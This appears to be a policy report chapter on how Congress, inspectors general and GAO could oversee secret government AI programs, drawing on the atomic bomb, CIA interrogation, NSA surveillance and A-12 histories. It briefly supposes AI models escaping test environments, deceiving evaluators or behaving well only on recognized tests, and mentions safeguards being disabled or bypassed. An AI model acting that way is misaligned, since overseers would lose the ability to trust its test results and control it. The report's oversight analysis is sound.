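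Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code governs special access programs in the Defense Department. By March 1 each year, the secretary must send the defense committees (Armed Services and Appropriations in each chamber) a report that briefly describes each program and gives its main milestones and costs. A new program may not begin until 30 days after these committees are notified. The secretary can waive the requirement to include information in the report if including it would harm national security. That information then goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, about a dozen people at most. Section 119 does not require the department to report accidents or failed safety tests.

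### Which committees would hear about an AI program

Congress divides its committees by agency and subject, and none of them has authority over AI as a whole.

| Where the program sits | Who has a legal claim to notice | Who would probably not hear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department, as a special access program | Armed Services and Appropriations; only their leaders if the secretary waives normal reporting | Science, Commerce and Homeland Security committees; the intelligence committees unless the work counts as intelligence |
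| Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories | Armed Services and Appropriations, under a law similar to section 119 | The energy and science committees that oversee the department's civilian research |
| An intelligence agency | The intelligence committees, and Appropriations for the money; Armed Services shares the NSA | Science, Commerce, Judiciary and Homeland Security committees |
| Commerce Department | Nobody under a special notification law; the Senate Commerce and House Science committees can ask | The intelligence and Armed Services committees |

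Where an agency places a secret AI program determines which legislators oversee it. If officials moved a model from a weapons laboratory to the CIA, the legislators who had followed its early failures could stop receiving information about it, and the new overseers might not know what to ask.

The secret review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409 is hard to place in this scheme. The NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department, runs the benchmark. But government lawyers could argue that testing an American company's product is cybersecurity work and so falls outside the duty to report intelligence activities. The order does not settle the question.

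The gaps between committees already cause problems in other fields. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), barriers between military and intelligence special access programs in space "impede oversight". The defense committees have agreed to give the intelligence committees one-time briefings on selected military programs. The Senate committee also holds an annual briefing with the heads of the spy satellite agency and the Space Force, where officials are supposed to provide all compartmented information on the subject. A similar joint briefing on AI would be easy to arrange once someone knew that there were programs to compare.

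### From seven legislators to a powerful joint committee

During the Second World War, Congress had none of these rights. The army paid for the early work on the atomic bomb out of general accounts for engineering and war production. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and two colleagues told three House leaders what the money was for, and in June they told four senators. The seven agreed to help get the funds approved without debate. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

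In 1943, a Senate committee on waste in war production, led by Harry Truman, began asking about a huge plant in Washington state. Stimson asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received a full account only after he became president in April 1945. The arrangement succeeded in terms of secrecy and speed, since Congress did not reveal the project and the bomb was ready within three years. But it provided almost no oversight, because the seven legislators who had been briefed could only approve or refuse a sum of money and had no experts of their own to tell them whether the plants were safe.

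Congress oversaw atomic energy much more closely after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Congress later reused the phrase for the intelligence committees. Joint committees normally only study issues, but this one could send bills to both chambers, and nearly all atomic legislation passed through it. From 1954 every government agency had to give it any information it requested about atomic energy. It also gained control over authorizing the commission's spending. Its members served for years, and its staff had the clearances to accompany them into the laboratories.

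In late 1960, members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe that held American nuclear weapons, and took along Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew later recalled seeing allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young soldier with a rifle, who did not know what to do if a pilot tried to take off. The committee reported to President Kennedy that American control over the weapons was inadequate, and pressed for electronic locks that weapons engineers were developing. Some military officers worried that the locks would fail in wartime, but Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe in 1962. The committee found the fault because it had access to the bases and brought somebody who understood the weapons, and it was able to take its findings to the president.

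The committee was also enthusiastic about nuclear technology. Its members pushed for the hydrogen bomb, pressed a reluctant commission to build power reactors faster, and backed a nuclear-powered bomber that cost about $1 billion. Kennedy canceled the bomber in 1961, before it had flown under nuclear power. Several members came from states with large atomic plants or laboratories. By the 1970s critics argued that the committee had come to promote the industry it was supposed to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

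That charge is fair but incomplete. In 1956 the commission licensed construction of a reactor near Detroit despite doubts among its own safety advisers, whose report it withheld. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman and a supporter of nuclear power, objected. In 1957 he helped pass a law that made the advisers a statutory body and required them to report publicly on reactor license applications. So a committee that favors a technology can still object when officials hide bad news about it, though it is less likely to ask whether the technology should go ahead. A joint committee on AI would probably attract members from states with laboratories and data centers, and would need some members with no such interest.

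### The intelligence committees and their limits

The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations exposed assassination plots and spying on Americans. The committees are far better informed than the seven legislators of 1944, but their legal right to information has often been less useful than it sounds.

In July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney briefed a few committee leaders on an NSA program that collected communications without court warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Cheney by hand the same day that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the program fully, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, days after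 the *New York Times* revealed the program.

Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, replied that Rockefeller had voiced support for the program in later briefings and that a senator has many ways to object. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed for a briefing of the full committee. But Rockefeller could hardly build a case against a complex technical program alone and from memory. Limiting notice to a few leaders was also legally doubtful. Alfred Cumming, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, concluded in a 2006 memorandum that it appeared inconsistent with the law unless the program was a covert action.

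In his letter, Rockefeller compared the program with Total Information Awareness, an unclassified Pentagon research project on searching large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. Reporters described that project, the public protested, and Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, although parts of the work continued under the classified budget. The NSA program involved similar technology but faced no comparable debate until a newspaper exposed it.

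The Senate committee's study of CIA detention shows how much a determined committee can find out, and how long it takes. The CIA told the committee's leaders about its harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects in 2002 but did not brief the other members until September 2006, hours before President Bush announced the program. In 2009 the committee began a full investigation. The CIA required the committee's staff to work in a building it had leased, on computers it supplied, and had contractors read the documents before handing them over. In 2010 about 900 documents that the staff had been able to access disappeared from the system. The White House withheld some 9,400 more.

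In January 2014 CIA employees searched the part of the system reserved for the committee to find out how its staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported many of the committee's findings. The agency also referred the staff's conduct to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The CIA's inspector general found that five employees had gained improper access, and the director, John Brennan, apologized. A review board he appointed recommended no discipline, and the Justice Department charged nobody on either side.

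Even so, the investigators reviewed more than six million pages and concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate information about how harsh the interrogations were and how well they worked. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed much of this. In December 2014, twelve years after the first briefing, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, but the full report of some 6,700 pages is still secret.

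A committee investigating a secret AI program would face the same problem on a larger scale. The evidence would be on the agency's computers, and the logs of a heavily used model could fill more than six million pages in a day. Staff would need AI tools to search them, and the agency would probably supply those tools.

### What Congress learned about AI in 2026

Much of what Congress knows about the most capable models has come from the companies that build them. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was then holding back its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI was limiting access to a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. The briefings covered the danger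 to critical infrastructure and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had also briefed several other committees in both chambers that week.

Members of the committee also saw a demonstration of models with their safeguards disabled, including how someone might use them to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterward that Congress was "light years behind". The demonstration was possible because the models were commercial products and the companies wanted to talk about them. If the same models were inside a Pentagon compartment, the companies would need the department's permission to describe them, and the Homeland Security Committee would have no special right to hear about them.

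The government's own findings became public at a hearing on June 11, where Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for mandatory testing before release. He said General Joshua Rudd, the NSA director, had told him that Mythos needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced the remark to an internal exercise, in which the NSA reportedly used the model to probe its own networks, though some people had taken it to mean a real intrusion. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, warned against taking the remark literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* found that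 no government agency had publicly confirmed the account.

Without Warner, the public might have known nothing about the test. But one sentence recalled from memory leaves out nearly everything an engineer would want to know, such as what access the model had at the start, how much help people gave it, and whether anyone was defending the networks.

Warner has also criticized how the administration handled the suspension of Anthropic's models. The day after the hearing, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the department cited an undisclosed security concern that officials later described as a narrow finding about a way around the safeguards. In his August 4 statement, Warner raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect".

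### The intelligence bills for fiscal 2027

Each year the intelligence committees write a bill that authorizes spending by the spy agencies and sets rules for them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee approved by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, includes a title on AI. Section 705, the provision closest to a notification law for AI, would require the director of national intelligence to send the committees recurring reports on any novel use of AI before an intelligence agency deploys it.

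That would be an advance, because the committees would learn of a use before it happened. But the section covers use rather than development. An agency could train a model for a year and see it fail safety tests before planning a use that it had to report. The section also covers only the intelligence agencies, so a military special access program could fall outside it. And officials would have to decide what counts as novel, so they could describe a far more capable model as an upgrade.

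Other sections of the bill would require the director to review the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal force and issue policies to reduce the risks. Agencies would have to label AI outputs that inform such decisions. The intelligence agencies' research arm would study how their use of AI might accidentally escalate a conflict. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would have to give private and academic researchers a facility for security research, including tests of models before deployment. Another part of the bill would repeal reports to Congress that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

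The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version on July 20. The committee says the bill would write the NSA's center into law, strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety, and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. The Senate bill already assigns work to such an officer, but no statute establishes the position, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* found it unclear whether anyone now holds it.

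The House bill would also "significantly" increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work, though the public text does not give the amount. The same committee would thus both promote the technology and check it, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. It also has trouble tracking intelligence spending. According to the bill, a significant part of the intelligence budget does not appear in the documents that agencies send to Congress. The bill would forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees. Federal News Network reported that only one intelligence agency has obtained a clean audit, although the law has required audited accounts since 2014. If the committees cannot trace what agencies spend, they could easily miss a secret training run.

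Secrecy can also stop members from debating a program they know about. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, was worried about certain intelligence activities and filed two amendments to the Senate bill's classified annex, which sets out the secret spending. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that the amendments had missed the committee's deadline, and the Republican majority upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report that he had filed them five days before the meeting and was not allowed to discuss the activities. He could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. Cotton may have been right about the deadline, but the public cannot judge what his ruling excluded from debate.

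Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress usually attaches the intelligence bill to the annual defense bill. The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, but a week earlier the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin debate on its own (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). In November, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on weapons technology and Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers could still change or remove the AI sections.

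### Annual reports and a two-month release cycle

A yearly report is frequent enough for an aircraft that takes a decade to build, but AI models change much faster. Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Fable 5 on June 9. Straight Arrow reported soon afterward that the company had finished testing a successor to Mythos.

Suppose a secret program completes a new model every two months, starting on February 1. Officials collect information for the annual report until January 31 and deliver the report on March 1. The February model misses that year's cutoff by one day, so the committees first read about it 13 months after its completion, when the program has six newer models. The December model has the shortest wait, three months, and has one successor by then. The average wait for the year's six models is eight months, during which the program completes three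 or four more.

The 30-day notice under section 119 would not help much, because it applies when the program begins and not each time the program produces a model. Quarterly reports with the same one-month lag would cut the average wait to three months, which is still longer than the time between models.

Congress could instead require notice when specific events occur. It has done this for sensitive military cyber operations, which the defense secretary must report to the defense committees within 48 hours. For AI, the events could include the completion of a markedly more capable model, an escape from a test environment, evidence that a model deceived its evaluators, and a decision to deploy a model that had failed a safety test. However, officials would have to decide whether each event qualified, and a cautious agency might overwhelm the committees with reports of minor incidents.

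### Whether cleared committees are enough

People who trust the committees with this work can point to their powers to demand documents, question officials under oath and cut off money. The classified schedule of intelligence spending has the force of law, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. The Joint Committee's visit to the NATO bases shows that legislators can find a technical danger in a classified program and get it fixed without telling an enemy where it lies.

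Few legislators have the time or training to judge a frontier model. They serve on other committees and run for reelection, and the intelligence committees have only a few dozen staff each to cover 18 agencies. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Without independent experts, members must rely heavily on the people they are overseeing, who may be too optimistic even when they are honest. In 1990 the defense secretary gave Congress a reassuring account of the A-12, a secret Navy aircraft that was already in serious trouble. Members can ask inspectors general to check such accounts, but only if something makes them suspicious.

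Members also have little freedom to discuss classified information publicly. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but their colleagues can punish them, and agencies may stop sharing information with them. In 2011 Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government secretly interpreted its surveillance powers, but he could not reveal the interpretation. Americans found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents on the bulk collection of telephone records. Congress ended that program in 2015.

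The Senate committee can lawfully publish a secret by voting to release it, and if the president objects within five days, the full Senate can decide. The House has a similar procedure. Neither committee appears to have used its procedure to publish a secret over a president's objection. The process is also far too slow for a dangerous model about to go into use, and a senator in Rockefeller's position could not easily explain to colleagues why they should vote for release.

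Allowing every member of the relevant committees to bring at least one cleared technical adviser to restricted briefings would answer Rockefeller's complaint but slightly raise the risk of a leak. The Senate Intelligence Committee already favors faster clearances or one-time access for AI companies and researchers, so that the government can warn them about foreign threats. Committees could use the same kind of access to bring in an outside scientist, as the Joint Committee did with Agnew. But the executive branch controls who receives this access, so a committee would need the agency's consent or a new law.

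## Giving inspectors general and government auditors access

Congressional committees mostly learn what agencies choose to tell them. An inspector general works inside the agency, with cleared staff and a legal right to its files, and so has a better chance of finding what the briefings left out. Congress set up most of these offices under the Inspector General Act of 1978. The primer *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Wilhelm 2023, updated August 2026) counts 70 of them.

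### Powers, appointment and removal

An inspector general may demand all records available to the agency that relate to its programs. Another law can limit this right only if it expressly mentions inspectors general. Congress added that rule in 2016, after the FBI had withheld records from the Justice Department's inspector general for years, arguing that other statutes protected them. Inspectors general can also take statements under oath and subpoena documents and data from contractors, but they cannot subpoena federal agencies. If officials unreasonably refuse a request, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the agency, even if the head ordered it.

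Inspectors general report both to the agency head, who has general supervision of the office, and to Congress. Routine findings go to Congress twice a year. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious or flagrant problem, the agency head has seven days to pass the report to congressional committees. Congress could learn this way in about a week that a model had escaped from its test environment, instead of waiting for the annual report on special access programs.

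The president appoints the inspectors general of the major departments, the CIA and the NSA, and the Senate confirms them. The U.S. Code requires candidates for the departmental posts to have proven ability in at least one of several fields, none of them technical, such as accounting, law or investigations.

Only the president can remove these officials. The president must send Congress a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" at least 30 days beforehand (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress adopted this wording in 2022, two years after President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. The 2022 law also requires temporary replacements to come from an inspector general's office, so a president cannot put a program's own manager in charge of auditing it.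 But Congress cannot veto a removal, and the Act does not restrict the president's reasons, as the Congressional Research Service has pointed out.

### When an agency head can stop an audit

Ordinarily, an agency head may not block an audit or investigation. Congress has made exceptions for departments that handle national security secrets, and these cover most places a secret AI program is likely to be. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the Defense Department's inspector general under the secretary's control for any audit that requires access to intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may forbid such an audit, stop one that has already started or withhold the information.

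| Inspector general | Who can intervene | When Congress hears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department | Defense secretary | From the inspector general within 30 days; the secretary's reasons follow within 30 more |
| NSA and three other defense intelligence agencies | Defense secretary, after consulting the director of national intelligence | Within 7 days |
| CIA | CIA director | Within 7 days |
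| Intelligence community | Director of national intelligence | Within 7 days |
| Energy Department | Energy secretary, by withholding nuclear secrets or intelligence | Within 30 days of the inspector general's receiving the reasons, which are due in 7 |
| Commerce Department | Nobody in the department | Does not apply |

The defense secretary's reasons could therefore reach Congress 60 days after the decision to stop an audit. By then, a program that completed a model every two months would have finished a successor to the model that worried the auditors. The energy secretary could use the power set out in the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* to keep auditors away from any model that a weapons laboratory had trained on bomb designs.

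All three officials in charge of the review under Executive Order 14409 can stop their own inspectors general, because the U.S. Code gives the treasury and homeland security secretaries similar powers. The commerce secretary has no such power, because the U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter puts that department under the ordinary rules. Its inspector general could examine CAISI's test results even if the secretary objected. But the Executive Office of the President has no inspector general. If White House staff informally decided which of CAISI's findings to publish, auditors could see only the evidence of those decisions in the Commerce Department's files.

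Agency heads have seldom used these powers formally. *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (GAO, 2009) found one case, based on responses from the inspectors general at the seven agencies then covered. In January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno delayed a report on the CIA, the Nicaraguan contras and crack cocaine because it touched on a continuing drug investigation. The inspector general published it unchanged six months later. Agency heads may hold back because they dislike having to explain themselves to Congress. But inspectors general may also avoid audits they expect their superiors to stop, and an agency can prevent an audit by not telling them about a program.

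### Three inspectors general for secret work

The Defense Department's inspector general covers the military special access programs where an AI project might be placed, and can subpoena testimony from people outside the government, including contractors' engineers and former officials.

The CIA's inspector general covers only the CIA. Congress made the office independent in 1989, after the Iran-contra affair. Under the U.S. Code, CIA employees and contractors who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs or contracts. If the inspector general cannot obtain significant documents after trying every alternative, the office must immediately notify the congressional intelligence committees.

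Congress created the office of the inspector general of the intelligence community in 2010. The inspector general works under the director of national intelligence and can investigate a program across agencies, which would help in overseeing a model that the NSA had trained and the CIA was using. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section, classification or compartmentation alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse the inspector general access. However, an agency's own inspector general may also want to investigate the same case. If the two cannot agree, the director and the head of the agency decide who investigates.

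These divisions make it easy to miss a problem that spans military and intelligence compartments. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a provision for the Defense Department and intelligence community inspectors general to jointly review how both kinds of restricted program are managed and overseen. Such a review could compare safety findings that the programs were forbidden to share.

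### GAO and the intelligence agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more independent than inspectors general because it works for Congress. The president cannot fire its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO has a general right to agency records and can sue for them, but it cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

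GAO gave up auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the CIA gave it too little access. In 1988 the Justice Department argued that GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities because Congress had left their oversight to the intelligence committees. GAO has never accepted this argument. In 2008 David Walker, then comptroller general, told a Senate hearing that GAO still had office space at the NSA but did not use it because nobody in Congress was requesting the work.

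In 2010 Congress told the director of national intelligence to write rules on GAO's access. Under the resulting Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued in 2011, agencies must cooperate with GAO but generally may not give it information for reviews of "core" intelligence activities, which include collection, analysis, counterintelligence and intelligence funding. A review of a model that sorts intercepted messages would clearly be excluded. GAO would have a better case for examining how the NSA tests commercial models, because checking them for dangerous hacking capabilities is closer to cybersecurity than to spying.

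Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 gives GAO no role. GAO can begin a review without one because its authority comes from statute. But if the order had directed the NSA to cooperate, it would have been harder for the NSA to rely on the exclusion.

### Two inquiries into secret conduct

In November 2002 a prisoner died in CIA custody in Afghanistan, and the agency's head of operations reported the death to its inspector general, John Helgerson. Helgerson then reviewed the whole interrogation program and finished his report in May 2004. He found that interrogators had waterboarded one prisoner 183 times and another at least 83 times, in ways that differed from the procedure Justice Department lawyers had approved. They had threatened a third prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. The program had produced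 useful intelligence, but Helgerson could not establish how much of it came from the harsh methods.

George Tenet, the CIA director, suspended those methods within weeks. The pause was short, and in 2005 the Justice Department issued new opinions that approved them again. The public saw a heavily censored version of the report in 2008 and a much fuller one in August 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, ordered an inquiry into the work of Helgerson's office. Helgerson kept his post, but the inquiry set an uncomfortable precedent for an inspector general who depends on the agency's cooperation.

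The second inquiry covered the President's Surveillance Program, the warrantless NSA collection that had troubled Senator Rockefeller. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the Defense and Justice Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review it. Their public summary, released in July 2009, criticized the White House for relying on a single Justice Department lawyer. His opinions contained serious factual and legal flaws, and secrecy kept his colleagues from checking them. Most leads the program sent to the FBI had no connection to terrorism. Many officials found it hard to name a specific success, although some considered the program valuable.

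The NSA's inspector general learned of the program in August 2002, about ten months after it began. Several former officials, including the lawyer who wrote the opinions, refused to be interviewed, and the investigators could not compel them. In October 2009 Congress gave the Defense Department's inspector general the power to subpoena such witnesses. *House Report 115-799* describes a later bill that would have extended a similar power to inspectors general more broadly.

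The review changed little in the program, which courts and a new statute already covered. It advised agencies to monitor the continuing collection carefully. The public summary did not disclose the bulk collection of telephone records that Snowden later revealed. The government released a censored version of the full report in 2015, after the *New York Times* sued.

Inspectors general can also check whether agencies are being candid with Congress. The CIA Inspector General's *Allegation of Misleading Congress* (2000) examined an email to officials in the agency's science and technology directorate about "internal taxes", the money that managers took from some programs to pay for others. The sender called the subject "out of bounds" with Congress and told staff not to discuss it "even if prodded". The inquiry began with an employee's complaint and took six months and 22 interviews. The report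 did not become public until 2017. An agency could use the same kind of transfer to fund an AI training run without its overseers knowing.

### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The firings included all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet departments. Trump did not give Congress the required 30 days' notice or detailed reasons.

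Eight of the 17 sued. In September, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law (Government Executive, 2025), but she refused to reinstate them before a final decision. She reasoned that being unable to work for 30 days was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). The president could also have fired them again after giving proper notice (FEDmanager, *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*).

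In the same ruling, Reyes paused the lawsuit to await the Supreme Court's decision on the firing of Rebecca Slaughter, a federal trade commissioner. She left the final merits and any back pay undecided, according to Law & Crime. By then, Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies and the Senate had confirmed one, CBS News reported. The notice rule remains in the statute, but the ruling reinstated nobody. A replacement may be capable of an honest audit, but now has good reason to wonder what would follow a damaging report on an AI project the president favors.

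### What an auditor of a secret AI program would need

Congress wrote these laws for auditors who read documents and interview people. An auditor of an AI model would first need the raw test results, including full transcripts of what the model did. A summary might report that the model passed 95 percent of its safety tests but omit that testers had discarded the worst runs. Existing law gives inspectors general fairly good access to these results. They can demand them from the agency and subpoena them from the developer, unless the agency head prohibits it.

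The same powers cover training and incident logs, since they extend to data in any medium. But inspectors general can only review records that exist, and the inspector general laws do not require an AI program to log its training runs or save transcripts. The agency could use its contracts to require developers to keep complete logs for a set number of years.

The largest gap in access is the ability to run new tests. The program's own results cover only what its testers thought to check, and a model may behave well on tests it recognizes. The law does not mention testing. An inspector general could argue that a model's weights are among the "other materials" open to inspection, but would still need secure computers powerful enough to run the model. The agency must supply office space and equipment, but its lawyers would probably not interpret that duty to include a share of a busy data center.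 Congress could resolve both problems by giving auditors an express right to test models and reserving computing time for them.

The law allows inspectors general to hire technical staff and bring in outside experts, but paying them competitively is harder. The intelligence community's inspector general can pay individual consultants no more than the daily equivalent of the top basic civil service rate, roughly $165,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. A contract with a specialist firm could avoid that cap if Congress provided the money, but the firm's staff would still need clearances and admission to the compartment. Inspectors general may also ask other agencies for help. One investigating a Pentagon model could borrow testers from CAISI, but only if CAISI could spare them and had not helped approve the model.

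## Checking cost and performance in secret technology programs

Inspectors general have too few people to audit every secret program, so they need a way to decide which to examine first. Rising costs and missed deadlines are often the earliest evidence that a technology is not working, and officials can measure both long before anyone can test the finished product. Far fewer people see these figures in a secret program than in an open one, and some of them have a stake in the program's success.

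The A-12, a Navy attack plane that the government canceled in 1991, is an unusually well-documented failure to check cost and performance in a secret program. Investigators later worked out which officials had known about its overrun and, almost to the day, when they had known.

### A fixed price for a secret aircraft

In 1984 the deputy defense secretary told the Navy to replace its A-6 bomber by 1994. The new plane was to be stealthy, or hard for radar to detect, and was a special access program from the start. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics on January 13, 1988, to develop the plane and build eight for flight tests. The first was due to fly in June 1990. The contract set a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The government and the companies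 would share the cost of any overrun up to the ceiling, and the companies would pay for everything above it.

The ceiling gave both sides a reason to avoid bad news, even though it seemed to protect taxpayers. A company that admitted it would exceed the ceiling was also admitting to a loss. Navy officials could tell themselves that the companies would have to cover any overrun, but that was true only as long as the companies could afford it.

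A design review in August 1989 found serious technical difficulties. The companies did not tell the government how these would affect the cost and schedule.

### Who knew about the overrun

By then a cost analyst at the Navy's aviation command had seen the trend. In a footnote to her summary for July 1989, she noted that one way of calculating the final cost put it about $200 million over the ceiling. The program manager and his business manager knew that performance was getting worse. In a draft budget paper that August, staff of the Pentagon's comptroller, who handles its budget, warned of overruns and delays.

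The people best placed to put this evidence together could not see it. A small cost management office under the defense secretary routinely checked contractors' figures on large contracts, and often found problems before the armed services admitted to them. Abba (2026), who was the office's senior analyst, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that classification shut the office out of the A-12's data. Aviation Week (1990) reported that Navy headquarters did not receive the usual performance report on the A-12, because the software for preparing it ran on a computer in a building that had no security clearance.

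In December 1989, as the Soviet threat receded, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four expensive aircraft, including the A-12. In January the program manager and other Navy representatives assured the review's working group that A-12 development would stay under its cost ceiling. Donald Yockey, a senior acquisition official, wanted the cost office to check the figures and got it access on March 26, 1990. One analyst went in that day and promptly told Gary Christle, the head of the office, that the contract was a disaster. By March 28 the office had estimated that the work would cost about $1 billion more than the ceiling and finish at least a year late.

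The estimate reached the top of the department within days, but it persuaded nobody with the power to act. John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, heard it on April 4, and an aide mentioned it to Cheney the next day. On April 13 Betti telephoned the heads of the two companies. General Dynamics thought the overrun might reach $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas expected none. Four days later Betti told Cheney that the A-12 had some cost risk and a tight schedule but no specific problem.

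Betti later explained that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new because the program's secrecy rules had kept him out.

On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the plane would fly by early 1991 and that its development would stay within the cost ceiling. The program manager told his superiors in a May 10 briefing that the companies had privately acknowledged on April 25 that they were "at or over" the ceiling, but in a written statement he said they first acknowledged this on May 4. Either way, Navy officials knew before May 31, when the Navy ordered six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. On June 1 the companies announced that the plane would be late, miss some of its requirements, and cost more than they could absorb.

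The secrecy rules allowed Cheney to tell Congress about the estimate, since the defense committees were entitled to hear about the A-12. He had heard about the estimate only briefly, and people who seemed to know the program better had reassured him. On an open program, reporters and outside analysts might have given the committees a second opinion.

### The Navy's inquiry and the cancellation

In July 1990 the Navy secretary ordered an inquiry under Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer. Beach concluded in November that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had used them properly. The companies' cost-tracking systems worked well and the analysts had read them correctly, but managers did not rely on their reports. According to Abba, one admiral held back the bad figures so they would not distract a senior official from approving the program's next stage. Government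 auditors at both factories had access to the program but skipped required checks. The companies kept billing from outdated estimates, and the government overpaid them by about $227 million.

The Navy secretary censured and reassigned two senior officers and asked a third to retire early. Betti resigned in December, after the inspector general found that he should have been more skeptical of the Navy's assurances. Abba was dismayed, because Betti had done more than any predecessor to make the department take costs seriously. The Navy inquiry recommended that the department fix any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused.

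By December nobody could give a firm price for finishing the work. The program office estimated $7.5 billion for the contractors' share alone. The Pentagon's independent cost group put the total, including the government's own expenses, at $10.6 billion. The Department of Defense Inspector General thought the lower figure understated the cost because it did not cover the aircraft that the contract specified. Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money, and on January 7, 1991, the Navy terminated the contract for default. The government had spent about $3 billion on the program, according to GAO, and had no aircraft. The lawsuit over who should bear the loss lasted until 2014.

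### Other secret programs that lost money

The Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile (TSSAM) was a stealthy cruise missile that Northrop began developing for the Air Force, Navy and Army in 1986. Its existence and overruns became public in 1991, which let GAO and Congress examine the program openly. The estimated price of each missile rose from about $730,000 at the start to about $2 million in 1994, and that December the Defense Department canceled the program before any missiles had entered service.

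Future Imagery Architecture was a plan for a new generation of spy satellites. In 1999 the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs such satellites, chose Boeing over Lockheed Martin, although Boeing had far less experience with the kind of optical satellite it was offering. By 2005 the government had spent an estimated $10 billion, including $4 billion to $5 billion in overruns. It then canceled the optical satellites and went back to Lockheed. Boeing kept the radar satellites, which eventually flew. An expert panel had warned overseers in 2003, more than two years before the cancellation, that the program was short of money, technically flawed and impossible to carry out as planned.

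Trailblazer was the NSA's attempt to find useful intelligence in large volumes of mobile phone calls and internet traffic. The agency relied heavily on contractors and never settled exactly what the system should do. It abandoned the project in 2006 after spending more than $1 billion, according to press accounts. Some NSA employees who had favored a much cheaper system called ThinThread complained to the Defense Department's inspector general in 2002 and later came under criminal investigation. The inspector general's auditors finished a critical report in 2004, but the public couldn't read it until 2011, and much of the text was blacked out.

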